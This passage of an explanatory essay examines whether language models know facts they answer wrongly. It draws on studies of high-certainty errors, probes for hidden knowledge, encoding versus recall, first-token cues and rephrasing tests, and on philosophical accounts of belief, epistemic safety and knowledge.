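*HACK* also checked the two labels by steering, which means altering a model's internal activity while it answers. Steering doesn't supply the fact, so it should help only if the model already has it. It removed up to 22% of the errors that the researchers had labelled as made despite knowledge, and less than 8% of the others. Since it did remove some of the others, the six-question test may miss some facts that a model has.

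Models are sometimes certain of a wrong answer even when they know the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured certainty by the probability of the first token, by the gap in probability between that token and the next most probable one, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors counted as certain by these cut-offs.

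The cut-off for certainty was sometimes low. In one test of Mistral-7B, it was a probability of 0.5, so a model that gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.73 would count as certain. But in the instruction-trained version of Mistral-7B, about 20% of the errors had a probability of 0.9 or more.

High-certainty errors also tended to recur when the prompt changed. The researchers compared two prompts, the story about the students and a request in the voice of a child with a school project. On one set of questions, Llama made high-certainty errors under both prompts on 27% of the questions where it made one under either. For randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size, the overlap was under 4%. The difference was smaller when certainty was measured by semantic entropy, at 7% against 3% in one case. These errors therefore depend partly on the question, even though the model can answer the same question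 correctly in another setting.

### Right answers that never appear

A test based on six replies can find knowledge only if the model sometimes expresses it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that a model holds but rarely or never states. They treat knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Given a list of possible answers to a question and some way of scoring them, the model's knowledge of the fact is

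$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}$$

The result depends on where the scores come from. One external score is the probability that the model would produce the answer. Another is the probability that the model replies "True" when shown the answer and asked whether it is true. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. The facts in the test questions were kept out of the probe's training data, so it couldn't have learned the answers there. If the internal score ranks answers better than every external one, Gekhman and colleagues, who trained the probe, say the model has hidden knowledge.

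One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The answer is Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine called the B58. The table gives the scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
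| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. When the answers are ranked by the model's probability of producing them, "Volvo" ranks above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so $K$ is 3/8. The probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones, so its $K$ is 1. But it gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct, so a perfect $K$ shows only that the right answers scored higher than the wrong ones, not that anything in the model clearly marked them as true.

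Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, $K$ was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, so the amount of knowledge that goes unexpressed varies a good deal between models.

For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model at temperature 1. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 were wrong, so the researchers added the right answer to the list themselves. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model hadn't produced it in any of the 1,000 samples. The figure falls to 7.2% if we count only cases where the model gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

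Repeating the question can't correct these errors. If a model gives no right answer in 1,000 attempts, its chance of giving one is probably no more than about 0.3% per attempt, by the rule of three. A test based on six replies would classify the model as not knowing the answer. But if the right answer had always been among the 1,000, choosing the answer the probe scored highest would have been right for 32.0% of questions. With the answers actually sampled, this method was right for 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding.

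Some of the 9% may be luck. If 1,000 attempts produce only four different wrong answers, as in the Volvo example, a random ranking would put an added right answer first one time in five. Luck is less plausible when the list is longer, and it doesn't easily explain why the probe beat the external scores in all 12 combinations of model and question type. But the 9% is only about a sixth of the questions on which every attempt failed. For the rest, even this test found no sign that the model could pick out the right answer.

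### Encoding and recall in larger models

A probe requires access to a model's internal activity, which companies don't give for their most capable models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) therefore designed a test that uses only a model's answers. They distinguish encoding (whether the model has stored a fact) from recall (whether it can produce the fact when asked).

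The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models, drawing eight answers to each question at temperature 1. To test encoding, they gave the model the start of the article, up to just before the fact. For example, one passage about the Scottish band Love and Money stops just before the name of its bassist, Bobby Paterson. The model either continued the passage or answered a question placed after it. The researchers counted a fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either task were right. They didn't let the model reason first, because it might have worked out the answer.

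To test recall, the researchers removed the passage and asked four questions. Two were direct, such as who the bassist was, and two were reversed, such as which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of another group. The model had to answer each question correctly more than half the time. They ran this part with and without thinking, their term for reasoning before the answer.

The strongest models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they couldn't recall 25% to 33% without thinking. The table gives the percentages for five of the models.

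| Model | Neither encoded nor recalled | Encoded but not recalled | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

(In the remaining 1% or so, the model gave the right answers after thinking although it had failed the encoding test.)

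The smallest model's errors look like ignorance, but the largest models had stored most of the facts they couldn't produce. If this is right, many of the largest models' errors are more like lapses than gaps in what they have learned.

However, the size of the gap between encoding and recall depends on how the two are defined. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it passes all four questions. Among the facts that GPT-5 had encoded, it passed both direct questions for 83% and both reversed questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. If only the direct questions counted, its recall failures would therefore be 17% of encoded facts instead of about 35%. A question that a model gets right on exactly half of its attempts also counts as a failure, so some of these failures are unstable errors that would disappear on another run.

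The encoding test could also be too generous, since a passage of about 100 words may help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess from the passage. Gemma 3 1B passed for only 14% of the facts, so a weak model can't guess most of the answers from the passages, though a stronger one may be better at guessing. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in the training text. A model can have stored nearly all of these facts and still lack many others, so the result doesn't conflict with the argument of Kalai and colleagues about birthdays that appear in the training text only once or not at all.

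#### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, taken from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, taken from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. But it could recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. If recall failed purely at random, the two recall rates would be about the same.

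Reversed questions were harder for 12 of the 13 models, a pattern that earlier research called the reversal curse and often took to mean that models learn a fact in only one direction. But when the questions came with four possible answers, the reversed ones were no harder than the direct ones, and for nine models they were easier. A model could often pick "Love and Money" from a list when it couldn't produce the name. This is evidence against the idea that nothing connects Paterson to the band, but it doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact in both directions, because multiple choice also makes it possible to rule out wrong answers.

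#### What thinking adds

In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the model had encoded but couldn't recall without thinking. It helped most where recall without thinking was worst. Gemini 3 Pro's recall rose by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. GPT-5's rose by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones.

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. The first is that thinking makes answers more varied, so a right one is more likely to turn up somewhere among the eight. But in models trained to reason, the right answers also became more consistent, which greater variety wouldn't produce. (In the Gemma 3 models, which reasoned only because the prompt asked them to, right answers became less consistent, so there the first explanation may be correct.)

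A second possibility is that the model infers the answer from other facts. It might combine the facts that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club, and infer that the band first played there. The third is that thinking helps the model retrieve a fact it has already stored. This fits the finding that thinking recovered less than 20% of the facts that a model hadn't encoded. The researchers admit that inference could also produce part of the difference between encoded and unencoded facts, because a model that lacks one fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. They prefer the third explanation because none of the questions requires several steps.

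This makes it harder to attribute an error to the model alone. If GPT-5 answers a question correctly only with thinking turned on, the fact was available to it only under that setting.

### Supplying the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found that when a model has stored an answer but doesn't produce it, much of the trouble occurs at the answer's first token. A model's uncertainty is highest there, and in their tests uncertainty at that token predicted errors nearly as well as the average uncertainty over the whole answer.

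They tested this by writing the first token of the right answer into the model's reply and letting the model continue with greedy decoding. Psychologists do something similar when they give people the first sound of a word on the tip of their tongue. The researchers used 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, ranging from 270 million to 72 billion parameters. They counted only questions whose answers have at least two tokens, since otherwise the cue would be the whole answer.

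On three sets of English questions, the one token corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. It corrected 40% to 50% of the errors in every model except the three weakest, and the models with 70 and 72 billion parameters were within that range. A random first token made every model less accurate. In the Llama 3.1 models, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, and a general opening phrase made no difference.

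The cue gives some information about the answer. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might say "Paris" after hearing that the name begins with P. Results in other languages suggest that this information matters. The cue helped much less in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter, than in English. Sok and colleagues therefore don't treat a corrected error as proof that the model had stored the answer, and they looked for further evidence.

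They first checked whether any of the model's own likely first tokens would have led to the right answer. One would have for about two fifths of the errors of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. In those cases the cue mainly selected a likely option that the model had not produced, and it corrected about half of the errors. In the remaining cases it still corrected 40% and 45% of the errors for the two models. The objection is most serious for this second group.

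To test whether the cue worked only by narrowing down the answer, the researchers paired questions with the same type of answer. Suppose the answers are Paris and London, and the model assigns the beginnings of both about the same probability for either question. The researchers tried each beginning with each question, so each was right for one question and wrong for the other. If the cue only narrowed down the answer, the model should continue right and wrong beginnings with equal confidence.

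All four models tested this way changed their answers about as often after a wrong beginning as after a right one. But they continued the right beginning more confidently than the wrong one for 60% to 67% of the questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. The models therefore responded to something about the right answer other than its type and how likely its beginning was.

The percentages may make the effect look larger than it is. Suppose a model always favours the right beginning when it has stored the answer, and is equally likely to favour either one when it hasn't. It would favour the right beginning 60% of the time if it had stored the answers to 20% of the questions, and 67% of the time if it had stored about a third. These estimates are rough, because a real model may hold a fact too weakly to favour it every time. But they show that the control doesn't rule out that many of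 the repairs in this group were informed guesses.

The models' reasoning without the cue provides separate evidence. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B reason through each question 16 times. At least one attempt succeeded for 77% of the errors that the cue had repaired, compared with 59% of all the model's errors. For the 70B model, the figures were 62% and 47%. So the cue tended to repair errors that the model could also correct without it.

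Users can't fix the errors this way, since they would need to know how the right answer begins. The researchers tried starting Llama 3.1 8B's reply with each of 36 characters and keeping the answer that the model scored highest. The 36 answers included a right one for two thirds of the questions, but this method improved accuracy barely more than ordinary beam search did, because the model usually gave a higher score to the answer with its own wrong beginning.

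### Rephrasing the question

A user can, however, ask the question in other words. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses this as a test of whether a fact is accessible. Its researchers tried each question in 30 rewordings, with several instructions about the form of the answer and five decoding settings. If the original question got a wrong answer, it received one of three labels:

- **Semantic illusion:** at least one of the other versions got the right answer.
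- **Expressed uncertainty:** none did, but at least one reply said that the model was unsure or didn't know.
- **Confabulation:** every reply was wrong and none expressed doubt.

The label "semantic illusion" comes from an experiment in which people say that Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark, although they know it was Noah. Farquhar and colleagues' example of a confabulation, the changing answers about sotorasib, would probably count as a semantic illusion under this test.

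The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions. The table shows the results with ten rewordings. For the second row, they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know".

| Instructions | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| One instruction invites "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

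More than three fifths of the errors were therefore on questions the model could answer in another version. When the model was invited to admit ignorance, most of the confabulations also moved into the third column. Many errors that look like firm false beliefs may be cases where the model had no good answer but was instructed to give one.

The large effect of rephrasing is compatible with the results of Calderon and colleagues, who found no significant difference in overall success rate between two phrasings in any of 104 comparisons. If a model answers some questions correctly only with one wording, and an equal number of others only with the other wording, its success rate is the same for both even though rephrasing changes many individual answers.

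#### Why the count can only rise

Adding more rewordings can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse, because a single right answer makes the error a semantic illusion regardless of any later wrong answers. The count of accessible facts therefore cannot fall as rewordings are added, so *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* treats the share of confabulations as an upper limit on the share of inaccessible facts. The labels had mostly settled after about ten rewordings.

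This reasoning treats every right answer as evidence that the model can access the fact. To check that the rewordings contained no hints, the researchers measured whether they made the right answer more probable on average, and found almost no effect. But a model can also be right by luck, and lucky answers also accumulate over repeated attempts. The table uses the pass@k formula to show how fast they accumulate if the attempts are independent.

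| Chance that one guess is right | At least one right in 10 attempts | At least one right in 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 3% | 8% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 13% | 75% | 98% |
| 17% | 84% | 99.6% |

The last two rows use rates from the experiment. For the typical question labelled as a semantic illusion, Llama answered only 13% of the rewordings correctly and Gemma only 17%. A model could reach about the same rates by choosing at random from eight and six plausible answers, respectively. At either rate, it would almost certainly pass a test with 30 rewordings without having stored the answer.

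Real attempts aren't independent, because similar wordings tend to get similar answers. This lowers the chance of a lucky pass, while the extra instructions and decoding settings raise it. The chance also depends on the question. A model that has stored nothing about a book is unlikely to pick its author from a list of eight, but it might easily guess which of a few countries won a tournament.

A stricter rule would exclude most lucky guesses, but it would also change the result. Calderon and colleagues require more than half of the answers to be right, and in a typical semantic illusion the model is right far less often than that. A strict rule can also miss facts a model has stored. In *Inside-Out*, the answers that the probe ranked first never appeared in 1,000 attempts, so they would count as confabulations here.

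Looking at the wrong answers would also help. If "Canberra" came up in 13% of the rewordings and seven other Australian cities each came up about as often, the model would probably be guessing. If nearly all the other answers were "Sydney", the model would at least have favored "Canberra" over every other city except Sydney.

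## Whether holding a fact amounts to knowing it

Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models they tested had stored many facts that the models couldn't produce without reasoning first. It seems natural to say that a model knows such a fact but fails to recall it, and calling the error a slip or a lapse assumes something similar. Philosophers disagree about whether the model knows the fact, partly because they disagree about what knowledge requires, even in people.

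The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets out the traditional account, on which you know that Canberra is the capital of Australia if it is true, you believe it, and you are justified in believing it. Most philosophers think all three conditions are necessary but not enough together, because a justified belief can be true by luck. The arguments that language models lack knowledge mostly concern belief and luck.

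### Whether a model has beliefs

In the traditional account of knowledge, believing something is closer to being sure of it than to thinking it probable. A model that names Canberra as Australia's capital on 73% of runs and Sydney on the others doesn't seem sure of either. If it has no belief about the capital, it can't know what the capital is.

One confident answer wouldn't establish that a model knows a fact. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for attributing beliefs to a model: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, the model's internal states should be mostly true, fit together, work the same way across subjects and guide what the model does. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) treated a model's confidence as its degree of belief and examined how that confidence responded to evidence. In probability theory,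 irrelevant evidence doesn't change a degree of belief, but the models showed low confidence when given irrelevant evidence.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) observes that language models seem to know a great deal, which would require them to have beliefs, since knowing something involves believing it. But people also learn facts from dictionaries, and it is doubtful that a dictionary knows anything. The paper also points out that a false belief is defective simply because it is false. Someone who wrongly believes that he is the head chef at a French restaurant has made an error, even if the belief benefits him. It isn't obvious that the same standard applies to a model's internal states. If the training text often called Sydney the capital of Australia, a state that makes "Sydney" probable helps the model predict text, even though the answer is false.

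Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the question into one of prediction. If a model has a belief, a single number for its strength should predict the model's replies to many different requests. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a survey experiment would give the higher result. They made 16 requests about each case, some for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at given odds. For yes-or-no decisions they assumed that

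$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})} = \alpha + \beta \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $z$ is the strength of the belief in that case, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend only on the type of request. They estimated $z$ from one type of reply and used it to predict the other.

For the most capable models, the predictions put replies in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Smolin and Wilder sampled every reply at temperature 1, so random variation between runs doesn't rule out an underlying belief. But their test measures only whether the replies are consistent with one another, so a model that firmly favoured Sydney in every kind of request would pass.

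### Answers that could easily have been wrong

Even if the model has a belief, that belief may be true only by luck. The philosopher Ernest Sosa proposed that knowledge has to be safe, which means, roughly, that the person could not easily have held the belief and been wrong.

This condition is too easy to satisfy if applied literally. Canberra is the capital of Australia in every nearby situation, so every run that answers "Canberra" is right, and the runs that answer "Sydney" don't count because they express a different belief. Duncan Pritchard and Timothy Williamson have defended broader versions, under which a belief isn't knowledge if the same way of forming a belief could easily have led to a false one. Under those versions, a model that is right on 70% of runs doesn't know the answer even on the runs where it is right. Another draw from the same probabilities is about as near a situation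 as there could be, and 30% of draws give a false answer.

On a strict reading of safety, no answer sampled at a temperature above zero is ever knowledge, because some possible run names the wrong city, however rarely. A looser reading that allows a low rate of error needs a cut-off, for people as well as models, since human memory also fails now and then. Williamson doesn't offer one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks one may have to decide whether a person knows something before deciding whether the belief was safe. Safety in his sense therefore can't settle a case where people already disagree about knowledge.

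Anneborg (2020), in *Computing Machinery and Knowledge*, applies Sosa's ability-based account to machines. On this account, a belief should be accurate (true), adroit (formed with skill) and apt (true because of the skill). An archer who hits the target with 70% of her shots could easily have missed with any one of them, but each hit is still due in good part to her skill. Similarly, a model that picks "Canberra" 70% of the time, out of all the cities it could name, does much better than chance because of what it learned in training. Ability can therefore count towards the model knowing the answer where safety counts against it, although an ability account may also require a success rate above 70% for knowledge.

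Sosa divides a competence into seat, shape and situation. A good driver who is drunk keeps the basic skill (the seat) but is not in the right condition (the shape) to use it, and an icy road is also the wrong situation for it. In a language model, the seat might be what training stored, the shape might be settings such as the temperature, and the situation might be the prompt. A fact that the model produces only after reasoning would then resemble a skill that the driver can use only when sober.

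*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the same ideas to models that act correctly but give an incorrect explanation. It counts such a success as luck, and therefore not knowledge. If a model answered "Canberra, because it is the largest city in Australia", the answer would be accurate but apparently not apt. This judgment assumes the explanation describes how the model reached its answer. But a model can also give the right answer for a good reason and then make up a bad explanation, as people sometimes do.

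### Indifference to truth

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense. In their view, ChatGPT either has no intentions, and so doesn't intend to convey the truth, or has intentions that reflect its design, which is to produce convincing, human-like text. Either way, they conclude, it is indifferent to the truth, even when its answer is right. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) summarises their distinction between soft bullshit, which requires only this indifference, and hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about the speaker's motives. Hicks, Humphries and Slater are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind and more tentative about the hard kind.

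Some philosophers think that knowing requires an effort to get things right. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts one such account, by Linda Zagzebski, to language models. Under this adaptation, a model knows a fact only if the fact is true, the model believes it, and the belief has a cause motivated only by truthfulness. If nothing in the model aims at truth, it fails this condition on every question.

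The first half of the argument would also apply to a talking clock, which has no intentions either, yet nobody would call its announcements bullshit. Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept that not caring about anything doesn't make a rock a bullshitter, and reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces what look like independent statements, but a talking clock does too. The difference is that the clock's makers built it to tell the time correctly, so the argument depends on what a system's makers built it to do. Developers now also train models with rewards for correct answers, so the premise that these models weren't built to be correct is weaker than it was.

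*Machine Bullshit* gives another reason to think the indifference isn't fixed. It introduces a Bullshit Index to measure indifference to truth, and finds that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people approve of, is associated with greater indifference. If training can increase indifference, different training may be able to reduce it. *The Polite Liar* (2025) also traces the problem to training incentives. It judges outputs as claims to knowledge without assuming the model has mental states. By that standard, a model that states when a package will arrive without access to tracking data has made an unjustified claim, whether or not it cares about the truth.

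The charge of bullshit also doesn't cover everything a chatbot writes. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) points out that people don't expect apologies to track the truth in the way they expect assertions to. A model's apology for writing "Sydney" would count as bullshit only under a broader definition than Frankfurt's.

But a speaker can be indifferent to the truth and still know it. A politician may know the unemployment rate and quote whatever number sounds better. Frankfurt's complaint is about how such a person speaks, so even if it applies to language models, it doesn't show that they lack the facts.

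### The unconfident examinee

In 1966, the philosopher Colin Radford described a possible case of knowledge without belief. A student named Jean is certain he doesn't know any English history. When someone asks him for dates, he feels that he is guessing, but he gets many right, including 1603 for the death of Queen Elizabeth I. Radford thought Jean knew the date without believing it.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, tested whether other people agree. In their version, a student named Kate has studied the date and recited it to a friend a few hours before the exam. She panics when the teacher announces that one minute is left, can't recall the date, and writes "1603" as a guess. Of 30 people, 87% said Kate knew the date, but only 37% of another 30 said she believed it. In another story, a driver has read that a bridge is closed but, absorbed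 in his music, takes his usual route towards it, much like Norman's driver on the way to the fish store. 67% said the driver knew the bridge was closed, and 50% said he believed it.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel explain these answers with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's idea that "know" describes a capacity and "believe" describes a tendency. Someone may know how to juggle six balls and still drop them on most attempts. On this view, a model that names Canberra in a minority of its runs could have the capacity without the tendency.

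The two standard replies to Radford would also apply to a model. David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer say that the student does believe the date without realising it. Others say that the student doesn't know it, because someone who thinks they are guessing has no justification for their answer. The model would both believe and know the fact under the first reply, but would not know it under the second.

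The comparison works only if the model's right answers come from something it has learned. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel assume that Kate wrote "1603" because of a trace of her earlier studying. If she had picked at random from ten plausible years and been lucky, few people would say that she knew. Nor would they say that a model knows a fact if it gets one wording out of 30 right by luck. The encoding tests provide better evidence than an occasional right answer, because they test for the trace directly. Kate was also right without being confident, whereas a model that answers "Sydney" is often confident and wrong. Her case makes it easier to credit a model with knowledge when it gives a right answer without confidence, but it isn't evidence that a model knows the right answer when it confidently gives a wrong one.

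#### In-between belief

Some cases may have no definite answer. Schwitzgebel, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, treats a belief as a pattern of dispositions to act, think and feel. A person may fit only part of the pattern, and then it is not quite right either to say that the person has the belief or to deny it. His examples include people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but often act as if they weren't.

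Language models can have mixed dispositions too. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia but tells a tourist that the national parliament is in Sydney. On Schwitzgebel's account, we could describe what it does in each setting without also deciding whether it believes that Canberra is the capital. If belief doesn't have to be all or nothing, an answer that varies from run to run isn't proof that the model has no belief.

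*Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023) argues against this account, which Schwitzgebel calls superficial because it defines belief only by surface patterns. Deep accounts identify a belief with whatever inside the system causes those patterns. The two kinds of account would disagree about the facts that Gekhman and colleagues found with a probe but never saw in 1,000 answers. A deep account could count the internal signal as a belief, provided it has some effect on what the model does, while on a dispositional account a model that never acts on a fact hardly believes it.

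Another objection is that in-between cases are just intermediate degrees of belief. Smolin and Wilder's results favour this for the tasks they studied, since adding a second number for each case didn't detectably improve their predictions. But those tasks all involved real uncertainty, and a model's replies about settled facts might be less orderly.

### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge that underlies an ability, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a given occasion. In Millière and Rathkopf's examples, a student who cheats on a test performs well without competence, while a student who knows the material but freezes from anxiety performs badly despite having it. They point out that psychologists apply the distinction to both successes and failures in people, but researchers studying language models use it almost exclusively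 to question successes.

According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a failure shows that a model lacks an ability only if no equally good explanation is consistent with the model having it. People could use this rule to excuse any failure, so the alternative explanation needs evidence of its own. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one kind of evidence. In a test of whether a model can follow what someone else wrongly believes, a base model may fail because it can't produce the required format. Researchers can test this explanation by checking whether the model gives the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one.

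*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests drawing the line in the same place. It treats the probabilities a model assigns to pieces of text as competence and its replies to prompts as performance. On this view, if "Canberra" has a probability of 73% and the model samples "Sydney" by chance, the error is a failure of performance. If the two probabilities are swapped, "Sydney" reflects a lack of competence. But the probabilities also change with the prompt, and they can be close to zero for a fact that a probe still detects, so they may understate what a model has stored.

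The same paper discusses an objection by the linguist Roni Katzir. People can recover from a linguistic error if given more time, but Katzir held that "further time and resources are of no use" to language models. That is no longer true, at least for facts, because extra reasoning helps models recall many facts they couldn't otherwise produce.

The same rule should apply to errors by models and by people. *Language Models as Models of Language* suggests that researchers could either give less weight to some of a model's performance errors, as they do with people, or count human errors too, under matched conditions.

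### One fact in four phrasings

Researchers who test what a model knows have to choose a definition of knowledge, often without stating it. According to Fierro and colleagues, they most often give the model a true sentence with a blank, such as "The capital of Germany is ___", and count the fact as known if at least one wording produces the right answer. Other researchers require the right answer for every paraphrase.

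Suppose a model gets the capital of Australia right in three phrasings out of four. It always answers "Sydney" to the fourth, "What is the capital of the country that Sydney is in?" A second model gets each of the four phrasings right on 75% of runs, so both models average 75% accuracy. The table shows whether each model knows the fact under five standards. The percentages are the second model's chance of passing if the tester asks each phrasing once.

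| Standard | Three phrasings always right, one always wrong | Every phrasing right on 75% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Some phrasing succeeds | Yes | Yes, 99.6% of the time |
| More than half succeed | Yes | Yes, 74% of the time |
| Every phrasing succeeds | No | Yes, 32% of the time |
| Safety, where only runs of the same phrasing are nearby | Yes, in the three phrasings | No |
| Safety, where other phrasings are nearby too | No | No |

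Under the first three standards, whether the second model counts as knowing the fact depends partly on luck during the test. Under the safety standard, the answer for the first model depends on whether the user could easily have typed the fourth phrasing instead.

Juan Comesaña's counterexample to safety fits this case closely. Judy has accurate directions to a Halloween party and gives them to every guest, but the host has told her that the party will move if she sees Michael. One guest almost comes dressed as Michael but decides against it, gets the right directions and finds the party. He could easily have ended up with a false belief, because Judy would have taken him for Michael, but Comesaña thinks he knows where the party is. By the same reasoning, a model that knows a fact under the phrasing a user chose wouldn't lose that knowledge because the user almost chose a misleading one.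 A defender of safety can reply that the costume wasn't a near enough possibility, but then someone again has to decide what counts as near.

Fierro and colleagues show the same dependence on definitions with a real model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct said that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. On the strictest of their definitions, knowledge is a true belief held along with everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it. The model doesn't meet this definition because its claim that mammals don't lay eggs conflicts with what it said about platypuses. On a looser, practical definition, which requires only that the belief usually lead to correct and relevant predictions, it does know that platypuses are mammals. It also meets a version of the traditional account, since it could give a correct step-by-step justification.

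The strict definition would also exclude most people. Many of us would say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that they generally don't, and nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) makes a similar objection to strict definitions of belief, many of which exclude beliefs that people hold.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists. The definition based on intellectual virtue was popular with both groups, although it is one of the hardest to test in a model. Asked whether language models know anything in practice, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. More people in both groups said that models could know things in theory, with 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists saying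 yes.

### The answer, the run or the model

People who say "the model knows" may mean different things by "the model". A single answer can be true or well supported, but it doesn't know anything. Sampling determines which answer appears, and "Canberra" is equally true whether its probability was 73% or 99.99%. Someone who sees only the answer can't tell how easily it might have been wrong.

A run is the model together with the text so far, including any reasoning. Sampling affects a run more deeply, because an early draw can steer the reasoning towards one answer or another. Smolin and Wilder studied this by letting a model reason for a while, splitting the run into branches and measuring each branch's beliefs separately. They found that beliefs changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on, and concluded that distinguishing one run's beliefs from the underlying model's will sometimes be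 useful.

Sampling an answer doesn't change the trained model. If "know" applies to what the model has stored, one unlucky draw of "Sydney" doesn't remove the knowledge, just as one wrong answer doesn't show that a person has forgotten a fact. Safety applies better to runs than to stored facts, because it depends on the sampling settings. A model that favours "Canberra" is safe from an unlucky draw at temperature zero but not at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature could reasonably be said to make the running system more reliable, but not to teach the model Australia's capital.

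Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, considers the whole dialogue system as well as the language model inside it. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. The idea of having beliefs at least makes sense for the whole system, but the system still can't take full part in human talk about truth because it doesn't share our world. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) adds that this was never meant as a claim about what models fundamentally are. Shanahan is interested in when people use words well or badly, and he dislikes philosophical claims that something simply is, or is not, a certain kind of thing.

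### Measuring behaviour instead

If the answer depends so much on how knowledge is defined, researchers could measure what models do instead. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) do this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, despite its title. They wrote 3,000 questions that a model should be unable to answer, about invented things, events after its training, very obscure facts and details missing from a document. They then recorded whether the model declined to answer, gave a qualified answer, gave an unqualified right answer or gave an unqualified wrong answer.

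The first score is the share of replies in which the model declines or qualifies its answer. The second is the share in which it avoids giving an unqualified wrong answer. If a model declines 50 questions out of 100, qualifies 10 answers, and gives 5 right and 35 wrong answers without qualification, it scores 0.60 on the first and 0.65 on the second. A third score compares the model's stated confidence with its accuracy when it answers without qualification. Across 14 models, the combined score ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, although nearly all of them did well when given a document containing the answer.

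These scores would be useful to a hospital or a law firm whatever philosophers decide about belief, but the question still partly affects them. Şenol and colleagues select questions by rules about what should be unavailable to a model, and they acknowledge that for the obscure facts they expect this but can't guarantee it. A model might have one of those facts stored, and a right answer without a qualification would then lower its first score.

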